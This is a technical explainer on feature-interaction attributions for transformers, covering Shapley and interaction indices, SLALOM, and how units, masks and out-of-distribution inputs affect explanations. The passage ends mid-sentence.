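# Explaining Transformer and Language Model Predictions with Feature Interactions

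## Token scores, masking and interactions

A feature-interaction explanation explains one output of a machine-learning model by scoring groups of inputs as well as single inputs. For text and images, the model is usually a transformer, the type of neural network used in nearly all current language models and many systems that classify pictures or match them to captions. A transformer's output is commonly explained with a heat map, which gives each word or small square of the picture one number, with large numbers marking the parts that mattered. However, some inputs matter only in combination. For example, "never" and "fails" are both negative words, but "never fails" is praise, and a separate score for each word can't show the effect of combining them.

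### Tokens, patches and attention

A transformer processes its input as a sequence of units called tokens. In text, a token is a word or part of a word. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. In the standard design that *Vision Conformer* (2023) describes, each block consists of a self-attention layer followed by a fully connected layer. Self-attention is the step that mixes tokens. For every position, the layer computes a set of weights over the tokens and uses the weighted mix of their vectors to update that position. In models that write text from left to right, only the current and earlier tokens get a weight. After a few blocks, the vector at the position of "fails" also depends on "never".

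In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied a standard transformer to images by cutting each picture into square patches of fixed size and treating each patch as a word. A picture of H by W pixels, cut into patches P pixels wide, yields HW/P² patches, so a 224-by-224 picture with 16-pixel patches becomes a sequence of 196 tokens. The attention layers are global, so a patch in one corner can affect the vector of a patch in the opposite corner from the first block on. The patch boundaries don't depend on what the picture shows, so a dog's head may be split across four patches that don't individually look like a dog.

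This mixing is already a problem for explanations that add up one score per token. According to *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (2024), transformers behave like a *weighted* sum of token importances, where each token's weight depends on which other tokens are present. In an example from that paper, BERT scores the input "perfect perfect" at 2.5, and an additive explanation can match this only by giving the second "perfect" a weight of zero.

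### From a prediction to a value function

A single-token attribution gives each token one score and gives no score to any group. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, wrote down the general form. The explanation is a function

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₙzₙ

where zᵢ is 1 if token i is present and 0 if it is absent, and φᵢ is the token's score. Taken literally, this is a strong commitment. It implies that hiding token i lowers the output by φᵢ no matter which other tokens are visible. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call the underlying premise the linearity assumption: different parts of the input contribute independently of each other. They list it as an assumption that researchers make when they use heat maps, and they are careful not to endorse it.

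To check the premise, we need the model's outputs for partly hidden inputs. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the six-word review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Each word is a *player*, a unit that the explanation can keep or hide. A player can also be a sentence, a document or an image patch. Replacing "never" with a mask token gives "Her acting [MASK] fails to impress", and the sentiment score drops from positive to negative. The same procedure works for any selection of words, so we can define the *value function* v(S) as the model's numerical output when only the players in the set S are visible.

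That definition leaves open which number to record and what to put in place of a hidden player. For a sentiment classifier, Kang and colleagues record the logit of the positive class, the raw score before its conversion to a probability. For generated text, they record a measure of how likely the model is to produce its original answer again from the masked input. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, stress that different replacements for a hidden player generally lead to different Shapley values for the same prediction.

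With n players there are 2ⁿ possible masked inputs, and each requires one *model call*, a run of the model. Six words need 64 calls, while 196 patches would need about 10⁵⁹. Assigning one score per player reduces these 2ⁿ outputs to n numbers, and the best-known method for doing so comes from cooperative game theory.

The *Shapley value* of a player is its average contribution over all orders in which the players could be revealed. Start with everything hidden, reveal the players one at a time, and note how much the output changes when player i appears. Then average that change over every possible order. Written over subsets instead of orders, the formula is

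φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The scores of all players add up to v(everything) − v(nothing), so they divide the whole output among the inputs with nothing left over. Lundberg and Lee showed that, among explanations of the additive form above, only this one has three properties together: it matches the output on the full input, it gives nothing to missing features, and it never lowers a feature's score when a change to the model raises or preserves that feature's contribution in every context. That theorem is the main argument for Shapley values. It settles which additive explanation to prefer and leaves open whether an additive explanation fits the model at all.

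Single scores can also come from a *surrogate*, a simple function trained to reproduce the model's outputs on masked inputs. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), fits a short linear formula to the outputs on randomly masked versions of one input, giving more weight to versions close to the original. The formula can be kept short with LASSO, a linear regression that penalizes the total size of the weights and pushes most of them to exactly zero. Lundberg and Lee connected linear surrogates to Shapley values by finding a weighting of the masked inputs under which the linear fit returns those values.

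Linear surrogates can do very well. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) used a LASSO fit to find which sentences of a source text led a language model to its answer. In their example, a question about the weather in Antarctica, the text had 98 sentences, and 32 masked versions were enough for the fit. Two sentences drove the answer, and the effect of removing both was nearly the sum of the effects of removing each alone. A pair score would therefore have been close to zero, and a heat map would lose very little.

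### "Never fails", worked through

The effects of two words do not always add. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sentiment model gives these outputs for "never" and "fails": v(nothing) = 0, v(never) = −1, v(fails) = −2, v(never fails) = +2.

The words can be revealed in two orders. If "never" comes first, it changes the output from 0 to −1, a contribution of −1, and "fails" then raises the output to +2, a contribution of +3. If "fails" comes first, it contributes −2, and "never" then contributes +4. The Shapley value of "never" is the average of −1 and +4, which is +1.5. For "fails" it is the average of +3 and −2, which is +0.5. The two values sum to the full output of +2, as they should.

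So both words get positive scores, although each is negative on its own. Kang and colleagues report the same pattern for their review sentence, where single-word methods attribute positive sentiment to "never" and to "fails". The scores are calculated correctly, but each one averages a case where the word makes the sentiment more negative with a case where it makes it much more positive, and the average doesn't show the difference.

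The missing piece is the *interaction*, the part of the pair's joint effect that the separate effects do not account for:

v(never fails) − v(never) − v(fails) + v(nothing) = 2 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 5

Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens, in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions*, interpret this difference as one player's contribution when the other is present minus its contribution when the other is absent. "Fails" contributes +3 next to "never" and −2 without it, a difference of 5. "Never" contributes +4 next to "fails" and −1 without it, also a difference of 5. With the pair term included, the output splits into −1 for "never", −2 for "fails" and +5 for the two together. Each word's Shapley value is its own effect plus half of the interaction, which gives −1 + 2.5 = 1.5 for "never" and −2 + 2.5 = 0.5 for "fails".

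The table compares the true outputs with two single-score explanations. The first adds up the Shapley values of the visible words. The second is the best linear fit to the four outputs, weighted equally.

| Visible words | True output v(S) | Sum of Shapley values | Best linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | −1.25 |
| never | −1 | +1.5 | +0.25 |
| fails | −2 | +0.5 | −0.75 |
| never fails | +2 | +2 | +0.75 |

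The Shapley sums are exact when both words are present or both are masked, but for each word alone they are off by 2.5 and have the wrong sign. The linear fit is off by 1.25 on every output. It accounts for about 29 per cent of the variation in the four outputs, and no other choice of word weights does better. Adding an interaction term of 5 for the pair reproduces all four outputs exactly.

The scores +1.5 and +0.5 also fit a model in which "never" alone gives +1.5, "fails" alone gives +0.5, and the two effects add. The heat maps of the two models are identical, so a reader needs the pair term (5 in the first model, 0 in the additive one) to tell them apart.

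### Order and sign

The *order* of an interaction is the number of players in it, so a pair has order 2 and a triple has order 3. The order of an explanation is the size of the largest group that can get its own score. A single-token attribution is therefore an explanation of order 1 (*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, 2024).

shapiq's *What Are Shapley Interactions, and Why Should You Care?*, a tutorial for a Python package that computes interactions, shows what a step up in order changes. The example is a model of Californian house prices and a house near San Francisco. At order 1, longitude and latitude both get positive scores. At order 2 longitude keeps a large score of its own, while latitude's own score vanishes and its contribution moves into the pair. The model was using latitude only to pin down a place.

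A triple's interaction measures how much a pair's interaction changes once the third player becomes visible. Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal show in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices* that it makes no difference which of the three counts as the third. They also warn that a triple with interaction zero has no *simultaneous* three-way effect, but the pairs inside it may still interact strongly. An example of a triple in language comes from the surrogate that Kang and colleagues draw for their review sentence, where the largest weight belongs to "never", "fails" and "impress" together, ahead of the pair "never fails". (Those weights are Fourier coefficients, a different quantity from the 5 above.) Higher orders make the list of interactions longer. A picture with 196 patches has 19,110 pairs and more than 1.2 million triples, too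 many to read through.

An interaction is positive when the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects, as with "never fails". Fujimoto and colleagues call this complementarity. An interaction is negative when the joint effect is less than the sum, which can happen for different reasons.

Individual scores can mislead when inputs are redundant. Suppose a language model answers a question from two documents that both contain the needed date. Either document alone raises the answer's score by 3, and so do both together. The interaction is 3 − 3 − 3 = −3, and each document has a Shapley value of 1.5. A reader who saw only the Shapley values would expect removing one document to lower the answer's score, but the score would stay the same.

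Another kind of interaction is suppression, where inputs cancel each other. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, examined a small network whose output is high only when exactly one of two features is on. A standard single-score method gave the same scores when both features were on as when both were off. Their pairwise method separated the two cases, with a negative interaction when both were on. In an idealised version, the output is 1 when exactly one feature is on and 0 otherwise. With both on, the interaction is −2 and both Shapley values are zero, so the features would look irrelevant even though each can switch the output.

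The sign refers to the output that v records. If v recorded the score for "negative review" instead, and that score fell by exactly as much as the first rose, every sign would flip. Janizek and colleagues also compared two sentiment models on "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a small transformer, classified the sentence as positive with 98.2 per cent confidence, and "not bad" had a positive interaction. A convolutional network (an older design that looks at neighbouring words) classified it as negative with 97.6 per cent confidence, mostly through negative interactions such as "movie bad". Although this is a single sentence, a developer could use its pair scores to see that DistilBERT had picked up negation and the convolutional network apparently had not.

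In longer inputs, the interaction of two words also depends on which other words are visible, so a method has to specify how to combine the different contexts. Game theorists worked on this problem decades before it arose for language models. According to Fujimoto and colleagues, Guillermo Owen probably made the first attempt, with an index for pairs. Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered it some twenty years later, and Grabisch extended it to groups of any size. *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players in cooperative games* (Roubens and Grabisch, 1999) then derived interaction indices from basic axioms, extending both the Shapley value and the related Banzhaf value. In machine learning, a version for tree-based models appeared in 2018, according to *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020), and Janizek and colleagues' work on deep networks followed two years later.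 *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) computes such indices for SigLIP-2, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, where scores for individual image patches and words do not capture the interactions between them.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model arrives at its output. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the two must be kept separate. They imagine a heat map that marks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking maps and would make better decisions, even though the maps would show nothing true about the model's reasoning. For the same reason, they argue that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness. Comparing an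 explanation with the words that annotators underlined, for example, measures plausibility.

Plausibility and faithfulness also differ in practice. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the explanations language models write about their own answers are plausible by default but not necessarily faithful. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, compared highlighted single tokens, token pairs and pairs of longer phrases. The phrase pairs did best on most measures, but they showed a trade-off between agreement with human annotations and one standard test of faithfulness, which measures how far the model's confidence falls when the highlighted text is removed. This trade-off matters to anyone who prefers interaction explanations because phrases read better than scattered words.

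For explanations built from masked inputs, a working definition of faithfulness is how well the explanation predicts the model's output on masks that weren't used to fit it, which can be measured without a human judge. The usual measure is R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for an explanation that does no better than always guessing the average output. Kang and colleagues compute it over 10,000 random masks. The "never fails" heat map shows why this test is useful. It marks both words as positive, which looks reasonable for a positive phrase, but the best linear fit has an R² of only 0.29, even on the four outputs used to fit it.

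This working definition is narrower than the one Jacovi and Goldberg give. Two models that react identically to every mask will get identical explanations, even if they compute their answers differently. A high R² also does not justify conclusions about the world outside the model. Sarpong and Commey point out that most attribution methods measure associations relative to a chosen reference, and that causal readings need further assumptions that authors rarely state. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg think a strictly faithful explanation is unlikely to be found, and they ask instead how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or input.

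## When single-token scores fail for a transformer

Interaction scores usually take more model calls than a heat map and are harder to read, so it helps to know in advance whether a heat map would be enough. An additive explanation can't account for "never fails", but one pair of words doesn't tell us how common the problem is. Leemann and colleagues proved a much more general result in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*. They showed that a simplified transformer can't compute an additive function of its tokens, whatever its weights, apart from trivial cases. The proof makes assumptions that real models and real explanations don't fully meet, so it doesn't establish that nearly every heat map of a transformer is wrong. Newer measurements show that additive formulas often predict language models fairly well.

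### Why the simplified transformer can't add

Attention weights are positive and sum to one, so an attention layer returns a weighted average of the tokens' vectors. Suppose the input is one word repeated k times. All k positions hold the same vector x, each gets a weight of 1/k, and the average is

x/k + x/k + … + x/k = x

however large k is. The rest of the network receives the same numbers for "perfect" as for "perfect perfect perfect", so the output is the same too. An additive model can't behave this way. If "perfect" has a weight of 1.5, the output has to be 1.5 for one copy, 3 for two and 4.5 for three. Letting the weight depend on the word's position doesn't help, because any non-zero weight at the second position or later makes the output change with length. The only additive functions that survive are constants and functions of the first token alone.

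More layers don't help either. After the first layer, all k positions again hold the same vector, which doesn't depend on k. The next layer therefore also averages identical vectors, and the argument repeats up to the last layer. It holds for any number of attention heads (parallel sets of attention weights within a layer), and for both BERT-style models, where each token attends to all others, and left-to-right models such as GPT-2.

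Work on counting has found the same weakness. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) points out that writing any sequence twice leaves the output of such a layer unchanged, because duplicating every item doesn't change an average. In an example from *Transformers need glasses!* (2024), a transformer without positional information, where every token can attend to all others, gives "10" and "1100" the same representation, which preserves the ratio of ones to zeros but not the count.

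### Position, start tokens and a test with ten words

The simplified transformer lacks positional embeddings, the vectors that models such as BERT add to mark each token's position. These embeddings would make the k copies of "perfect" differ from one another. According to *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, even a simple embedding that marks the last position removes the limit on counting.

Leemann and colleagues accept that positional embeddings could let a network tell lengths apart in theory, but argue that this makes little difference in practice. To output a sum, they say, the layers after attention would have to undo the averaging for every possible sequence. With a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens and inputs of up to 1,024 tokens, there are vastly more sequences than input–output pairs that a layer of BERT's size can represent. This argument is much weaker than the proof. The limit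 they cite applies to arbitrary pairs that a network would have to memorise one by one, whereas a network that has the average and the number of tokens only needs to multiply them approximately to get the sum.

A transformer can often determine the length of its input. BERT puts a special classification token at the start of every input. The proof treats it as an ordinary token, but in practice it means the input is no longer just one repeated token. If the start token and k copies of "perfect" all get equal attention, the start token's share is 1/(k + 1). This share falls from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4 as copies are added, so the model can infer the length from it. *Contextual Counting* (2024) describes trained transformers that used a start token this way. They had no positional encoding, and the attention head that produced the count attended only to the start token and the 1s in the relevant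 region, so its output depended on the number of 1s.

Start tokens may matter more than positional information in many current language models. *Know Your Limits* (2025) considers Llama-style models that receive the same vector at every position, and argues that their rotary positional encoding makes the positions distinct. But standard rotary encoding affects only the attention weights. The layer still averages identical vectors, so the proof still holds if there is no start token.

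Leemann and colleagues also tested whether ordinary transformers, with positional embeddings, learn to add up the weights of words. They chose ten words and gave each a weight, from +1.5 for "perfect" to −1.5 for "worst", with 0 for four neutral words such as "movie". They then drew random sequences of these words, with an average length of 15. The sum of a sequence's weights set the log-odds of a positive label (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "positive" to that of "negative"), so an ideal model of these data is additive. After training, the researchers fed the models "perfect" repeated a growing number of times. Simple fully connected networks came close to the correct outputs of 1.5, 3, 4.5 and so on. BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 gave almost constant outputs, even with extra layers. Shapley values for "perfect" should have been 1.5 at every length, but for BERT and GPT-2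 they were too high for short sequences and too low for long ones.

This is good evidence that trained transformers don't learn addition as a general rule. But "perfect" makes up only one word in twenty in the training data, so a sequence containing only that word is an extreme test. On ordinary sequences the additive fit was much better. For a two-layer BERT, the best linear formula had a mean squared error of about 0.28, while the true log-odds have a variance of about 5.6 (15 words at 0.373 each). If BERT's outputs varied about as much, the linear formula explained about 95 per cent of their variance.

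### One prediction at a time

The theorem rules out a single set of weights that works for every sequence of every length, but a heat map of one prediction only has to match the model on masked versions of one input. Masking an ordinary sentence doesn't produce one word repeated at different lengths. If a mask token replaces each hidden word, the length doesn't change.

A transformer can be exactly additive under these conditions. Suppose a single layer gives each of n tokens the same attention, 1/n, and the output is the average of one number per token. Replacing a token with the mask token then changes the output by the difference between their two numbers, divided by n, no matter which other tokens are visible. A heat map would capture these effects exactly for this input, although the same network is not additive across inputs of different lengths.

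So the proof doesn't show whether a particular heat map is good, but it does identify a cause of failure. Tokens share a fixed total of attention, so when a new token takes a large share, the others count for less, and a single score per token can't express this. The effect should be strongest when masking shortens the input by deleting words, or when a few tokens receive most of the attention.

### Two scores per token: SLALOM

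Leemann and colleagues built this competition into a surrogate called SLALOM, the softmax-linked additive log-odds model. Each token gets two scores. Its value u is the output the token would produce alone, and its importance s determines how much weight it gets next to other tokens. The predicted log-odds are

F = Σ wᵢuᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

where both sums run over the visible tokens. The second formula is the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to one.

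The BERT model in the earlier example scored both "perfect" and "perfect perfect" at 2.5, "worst" at −2.6 and "worst perfect" at 0.0. An additive model that gives a second-place "perfect" a weight of zero predicts −2.6 for "worst perfect", while SLALOM with equal importances predicts −0.05, the average of 2.5 and −2.6.

When words differ in importance, one can dominate the output. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "the" has a value of +1 and an importance of 0, and "terrible" has a value of −3 and an importance of 2.2. Since exp(2.2) is about 9, "terrible" gets about nine tenths of the weight, and the two words together score 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−3) = −2.6. "The" scores +1 alone, but adding it to "terrible" raises the score by only 0.4, from −3 to −2.6. Adding a second "terrible" would lower the score only to about −2.8.

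The scores can also be calculated from the model's outputs. The outputs for the single words, +1 and −3, are their values. The pair's output of −2.6 lies nine tenths of the way from +1 to −3, so the weights are 0.1 and 0.9, which give the difference in importance. If a model follows the formula exactly, an input with m different tokens needs only 2m − 1 model calls. This shortcut is numerically unstable, so the researchers fitted SLALOM to thousands of samples instead. A fast version uses random pairs of tokens from the input, while a high-fidelity version deletes up to five random tokens from the full text, as LIME does.

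SLALOM captures dilution and repetition but not negation, because it averages token scores, and an average always lies between the smallest and largest of its parts. If "never" alone scores −1 and "fails" alone scores −2, SLALOM must score "never fails" between −2 and −1, but the model in the earlier example gave it +2. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that their method scores individual tokens and doesn't cover the meaning of phrases. SLALOM is a better single-token explanation for some purposes, but it doesn't replace interaction scores.

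### How well SLALOM does

SLALOM's strongest result comes from a prediction test. The researchers removed up to ten random tokens from an input, used each explanation to predict the change in the model's output, and compared the prediction with the actual change. The high-fidelity version of SLALOM had up to 70 per cent less squared error than the next-best method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces an output back through the network's layers. LIME, SHAP (a standard way to estimate Shapley values) and LRP had similar errors, which may mean they were close to the best an additive explanation can do.

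Some of this advantage comes from the set-up. SLALOM fits two numbers per token instead of one, and the researchers fitted it to deletions much like those in the test. Shapley values average over contexts of every size, including nearly empty ones, so they aren't designed to predict the effects of small deletions. The comparison also left out explanations with pair scores, so it doesn't show whether SLALOM would predict better than a few well-chosen pairs.

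The advantage disappears when only the ranking of tokens matters. An insertion test adds the highest-ranked tokens first and measures how quickly the model reaches its original prediction. A deletion test removes them first and measures how quickly the prediction collapses. The table shows averages over three models on IMDB film reviews and Yelp restaurant reviews.

| Test | Better score | SLALOM, high-fidelity | SLALOM, fast | SHAP |
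|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, insertion | lower | 0.032 | 0.049 | 0.032 |
| IMDB, deletion | higher | 0.866 | 0.852 | 0.868 |
| Yelp, insertion | lower | 0.021 | 0.029 | 0.018 |
| Yelp, deletion | higher | 0.687 | 0.801 | 0.854 |

On IMDB, high-fidelity SLALOM and SHAP are nearly tied. On Yelp, SHAP is clearly ahead in the deletion test, and high-fidelity SLALOM does worst. This may be partly because the researchers combined SLALOM's two scores into one ranking by multiplying each token's value by the exponential of its importance. In SLALOM, the effect of slightly raising a token's importance is its weight times the difference between its value and the current output. A mildly positive word therefore lowers the score of a very positive review, which the combined ranking doesn't capture.

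SLALOM's fast version is also quicker than LIME and SHAP. With 5,000 samples per explanation, it took about 2 seconds, while LIME took 4 and SHAP almost 12. SLALOM's two scores, value and importance, can also reveal a model's weaknesses. In a case study with BERT, words such as "somehow", "anyway" and "without" had strongly negative values and high importance. The researchers changed a review's classification from positive to negative with four small edits, such as adding some of these words, while leaving its content essentially unchanged.

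These numbers come from models that were small even for 2024. The IMDB results used two-layer versions of BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, and the Yelp results used six-layer versions. The researchers also applied SLALOM to BLOOM, a language model with 7.1 billion parameters, but tested only plausibility, meaning whether SLALOM's scores matched the words that human annotators had marked. For two versions of GPT-4, they showed example heat maps but did not measure fidelity. No later test of SLALOM on newer language models appears to have been published, so the 70 per cent figure may not carry over to them.

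### Additive formulas on newer models

Studies from 2026 give some idea of how well additive formulas fit newer models, although none tests SLALOM. *Model Hypnosis* (Boix-Adsera and Tessler, 2026) fitted additive formulas to the log-odds of 16 open models on prompts with varied wording or contents. The formulas had a median R² of about 0.75 on new prompts.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B to choose between two drugs, policies or software products. Each option had four attributes, such as safety or efficacy, and each attribute was low, medium or high. A formula with one weight per attribute predicted 80 per cent of the choices on new problems. When the researchers repeated a problem or changed only its presentation order, a model's two answers agreed about 73 per cent of the time. Some of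 the 20 per cent that the formula missed is therefore probably noise, which pair scores wouldn't explain either.

The weights also contained real information about the decisions. In 314 cases, the attribute that a model named as its main reason differed from the one with the largest contribution in the formula. Removing the attribute with the largest contribution changed the choice in 59 per cent of these cases, while removing the one the model had named changed it in 36 per cent.

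Both studies used conditions that favour additive formulas. Each prompt had a fixed number of slots and only their contents varied, so the number of items competing for attention stayed the same. Free text with hidden words is a harder test, and Kang and colleagues directly measured how much an additive formula loses there by comparing SPEX with LASSO.

### When to compute interactions

An interaction explanation is likely to be worth its cost in these situations:

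- One word changes the effect of another. Negation is the clearest case, but there are others. Janizek and colleagues found that "painfully", which sounds negative on its own, had a large positive interaction with "funny" in DistilBERT. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, examined a small transformer that does integer arithmetic. A minus sign should have no effect there until a number follows it.
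- The evidence is spread over several sentences. Suppose one sentence names the office where Ada works and another gives the date when that office closed. A question about when Ada's office closed needs both, so the answer's score might be 3 with both sentences and 0 with either one alone. Each sentence then has a Shapley value of 1.5.
- The input repeats the same evidence. The heat map of the two documents with the same date, in the earlier example, looks just like Ada's. But removing one of Ada's sentences costs the full 3, while removing one of the documents costs nothing, and the pair scores have opposite signs.
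- The task compares two texts, for example a claim and the evidence for it. The advantage of pairs that Sun found came from such tasks. Choosing the right pairs remained difficult, however, and on one inference dataset the best agreement with human pairs was 57 per cent.

Single scores may be enough when the aim is only to find the most influential words. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested this on 100 inputs to a 0.8-billion-parameter model. LIME and two Shapley-based methods found influential words more reliably than a method that hides one word at a time. The simpler method also fails when evidence is repeated, giving each of two duplicate documents a score of zero. Single scores also suit inputs with a fixed set of separate attributes, as in Freedman and Toni's decisions, and long texts where one or two passages contain the whole answer.

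When it isn't clear which case applies, a linear surrogate is a cheap first check. If it predicts the outputs on new masks well, pair scores have little left to explain. If it doesn't, the missing part may be interactions, although too few samples or a noisy output can also cause a poor fit. For a particular pair i and j that looks suspicious, four model calls are enough for a direct test:

v(all) − v(all without i) − v(all without j) + v(all without both)

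For Ada's sentences this is 3 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +3, and for the duplicate documents it is −3. A result near zero means the two effects add when everything else is visible, but the pair may still interact when other parts of the input are hidden.

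## Choosing the units, the mask and the output to explain

Before running the four-call test on a pair, we must decide what counts as a player, what the model receives in place of a hidden player, and which number to record as the output. Changing any of these decisions can change the size of an interaction, and sometimes its sign, for the same model and input.

### Units

Larger units mean fewer players and fewer model calls. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) choose the unit to suit the task in *ProxySPEX*. Each word is a player in film reviews (256 to 512 players per review), and each sentence is a player in questions about Wikipedia articles (64 to 128). For pictures with captions, the players are the image patches and the words (60 to 85 in total). *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) suggests that a player in a business system could be a whole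 document or a section of a company policy.

The drawback is that interactions inside a unit disappear. If "never fails" in the earlier example is a single player, it gets one score of +2, which is the right effect for the phrase but doesn't show the interaction of +5 between its words. Merging also lowers the order of other interactions, so a triple of "never", "fails" and "impress" becomes a pair of "never fails" and "impress". With everything else hidden, the interaction between two sentences is the sum of all word interactions that include at least one word from each. If these are +3 and −3, they cancel, and the sentences appear not to interact.

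*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents FeatureSHAP, a tool that explains models that write or summarise code, using units larger than tokens. A language model (GPT-4.1-mini) splits a written request into pieces that must reproduce the request exactly when joined in order. For source code, a parser separates a function's declaration from its top-level statements. A prompt of 200 tokens might become 8 units, which cuts the number of possible masks from 2²⁰⁰ to 256.

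The units can vary between runs on the same prompt. Over ten runs, the most common split appeared 86 per cent of the time on average, but only 20 per cent for the least stable prompt. Vitale and colleagues also inserted a nonsensical sentence into prompts and kept the cases where the model's output stayed identical. FeatureSHAP gave this sentence 1 to 5 per cent of the total importance on average, while a token-level method gave it 4 to 10 per cent. This favours the larger units, although a sentence that changes nothing in the full prompt may still affect the output when other parts are hidden, so a small nonzero score isn't necessarily a mistake.

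FeatureSHAP scores each feature individually, and its developers leave interactions to future work. In their comparison, it needed about seven masked prompts per code request. Scoring pairs would need more prompts, since even eight features form 28 pairs.

Tokens can be too small to use as units, just as sentences can be too large. In *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) had to leave "goldfish" and "ipod" out of part of a model comparison because one model's tokenizer split them into several tokens. Using whole words as units would have given both models the same players.

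Some parts of the input can also stay visible throughout. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) always left the question visible when a task combined a question with a document, because the question tells the model what to do with the text. The explanation then describes the document given that question, and it contains no interactions between the question and the document.

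### What replaces a hidden player

There are four common ways to hide a player:

| Mask | What the model receives | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mask token | A placeholder, such as a special token or underscores | The placeholder still takes up attention |
| Deletion | A shorter text | Later words move forward, and the rest may form a new sentence |
| Neutral filling | A black or grey square, or a vector of zeros | The filling may look like part of the picture |
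| Blocked attention | The same input, with no attention to hidden tokens | The visible tokens share all the attention |

Deleting "never" from the review leaves "Her acting fails to impress", a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. Replacing it with underscores would show the model that a word is missing. For images, Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera warn in *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* that a filled-in value can add a new feature as well as remove the old one. They instead block attention to the masked patches, which vision transformers allow. Filling can also leave the input unchanged. Brain scans often have black corners, and filling a black patch with black changes nothing, so the patch gets a score of zero and has no interactions.

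The choice of mask can create an interaction by itself. Take the simplified attention layer from the previous section, which outputs the average of one number per token. Let "excellent" have the number 6, and "the" and "film" 0. With all three visible, the output is 2. Blocking attention to either neutral word raises it to 3, and blocking both raises it to 6. The interaction of "the" and "film" is therefore

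2 − 3 − 3 + 6 = +2

Replacing each hidden word with a mask token of value 0 instead gives an output of 2 in all four cases, so the interaction is zero. Both results are correct. Blocking attention measures the effect of removing the neutral words that dilute "excellent", while the mask token measures the effect of replacing them with unknown words.

### Heavily masked inputs

Language models learn mostly from complete sentences, and image models from complete pictures. An input that is four-fifths placeholders is *out of distribution*, meaning unlike anything in the training data, so training does little to determine the model's output for it.

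Hase and colleagues illustrate this with a BERT model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. Hiding the only word leaves a lone mask token, which never appears in the classifier's training data. The model's output for that token therefore depends largely on the random starting weights and the training settings, yet every word's score is calculated by comparison with that output. Most readers expect a score to reflect what the model learned from data.

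The errors can also be systematic. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe a vision transformer that correctly classified a brain scan as "tumor". When they masked irrelevant patches, the prediction changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Masking shifted predictions towards "healthy" across many scans, and they report that the severity of such shifts correlates strongly with the share of the input masked.

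A shift like this can produce false interactions. Suppose that hiding one patch, whichever it is, lowers the log-odds of "tumor" by 0.5, and hiding any two lowers them by 2. Taking the output for the full scan as 0, every pair of patches gets an interaction of

0 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 = −1

including pairs in empty corners. If hiding two patches lowered the log-odds by exactly 1, the pair scores would be zero, although each patch would still get a false single score.

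Hase and colleagues compared how much accuracy fell when they hid the same random 20, 50 or 80 per cent of tokens in five different ways. They trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa models on each of two text tasks. Accuracy fell least with mask tokens and blocked attention. Zero vectors were up to 10 points worse than mask tokens. Filling the gaps with likely words from a language model and averaging the predictions was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, perhaps because the new words added evidence of their own.

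That recommendation may not hold for newer models. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) reports that inputs with mask tokens, deleted words or blocked attention were all frequently out of distribution for an instruction-tuned Gemma model. Replacement words from a separate editing model kept the text in distribution, but they add new content, so the result shows the effect of a substitution rather than of missing information. Even built-in support for missing inputs can worsen the bias, as it did for a decision-tree model on two medical data sets in tests by Sridhar and colleagues.

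Another option is to train the model on masked copies of its inputs as well as the originals. When Hase and colleagues did this, accuracy on masked inputs rose by up to 22.9 points, accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by 0.7 points on average, and the differences between masks nearly disappeared. But this produces a new model, and an explanation of it may not apply to the old one.

Sridhar and colleagues leave the model unchanged and fit a linear correction to its output logits. This takes much less computation, and it reduced the bias on medical images, text and tables. However, the correction learns to give a masked input the same class as the complete one, even when the mask covers the tumour. It may therefore also remove part of the real effect of hiding evidence.

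### Choosing how much to hide

A simpler way to limit the problem is to hide less. In *p-weighted masking*, which Baniecki and colleagues use, each player stays visible with probability p, independently of the others. A mask that leaves k of n players visible then has the probability

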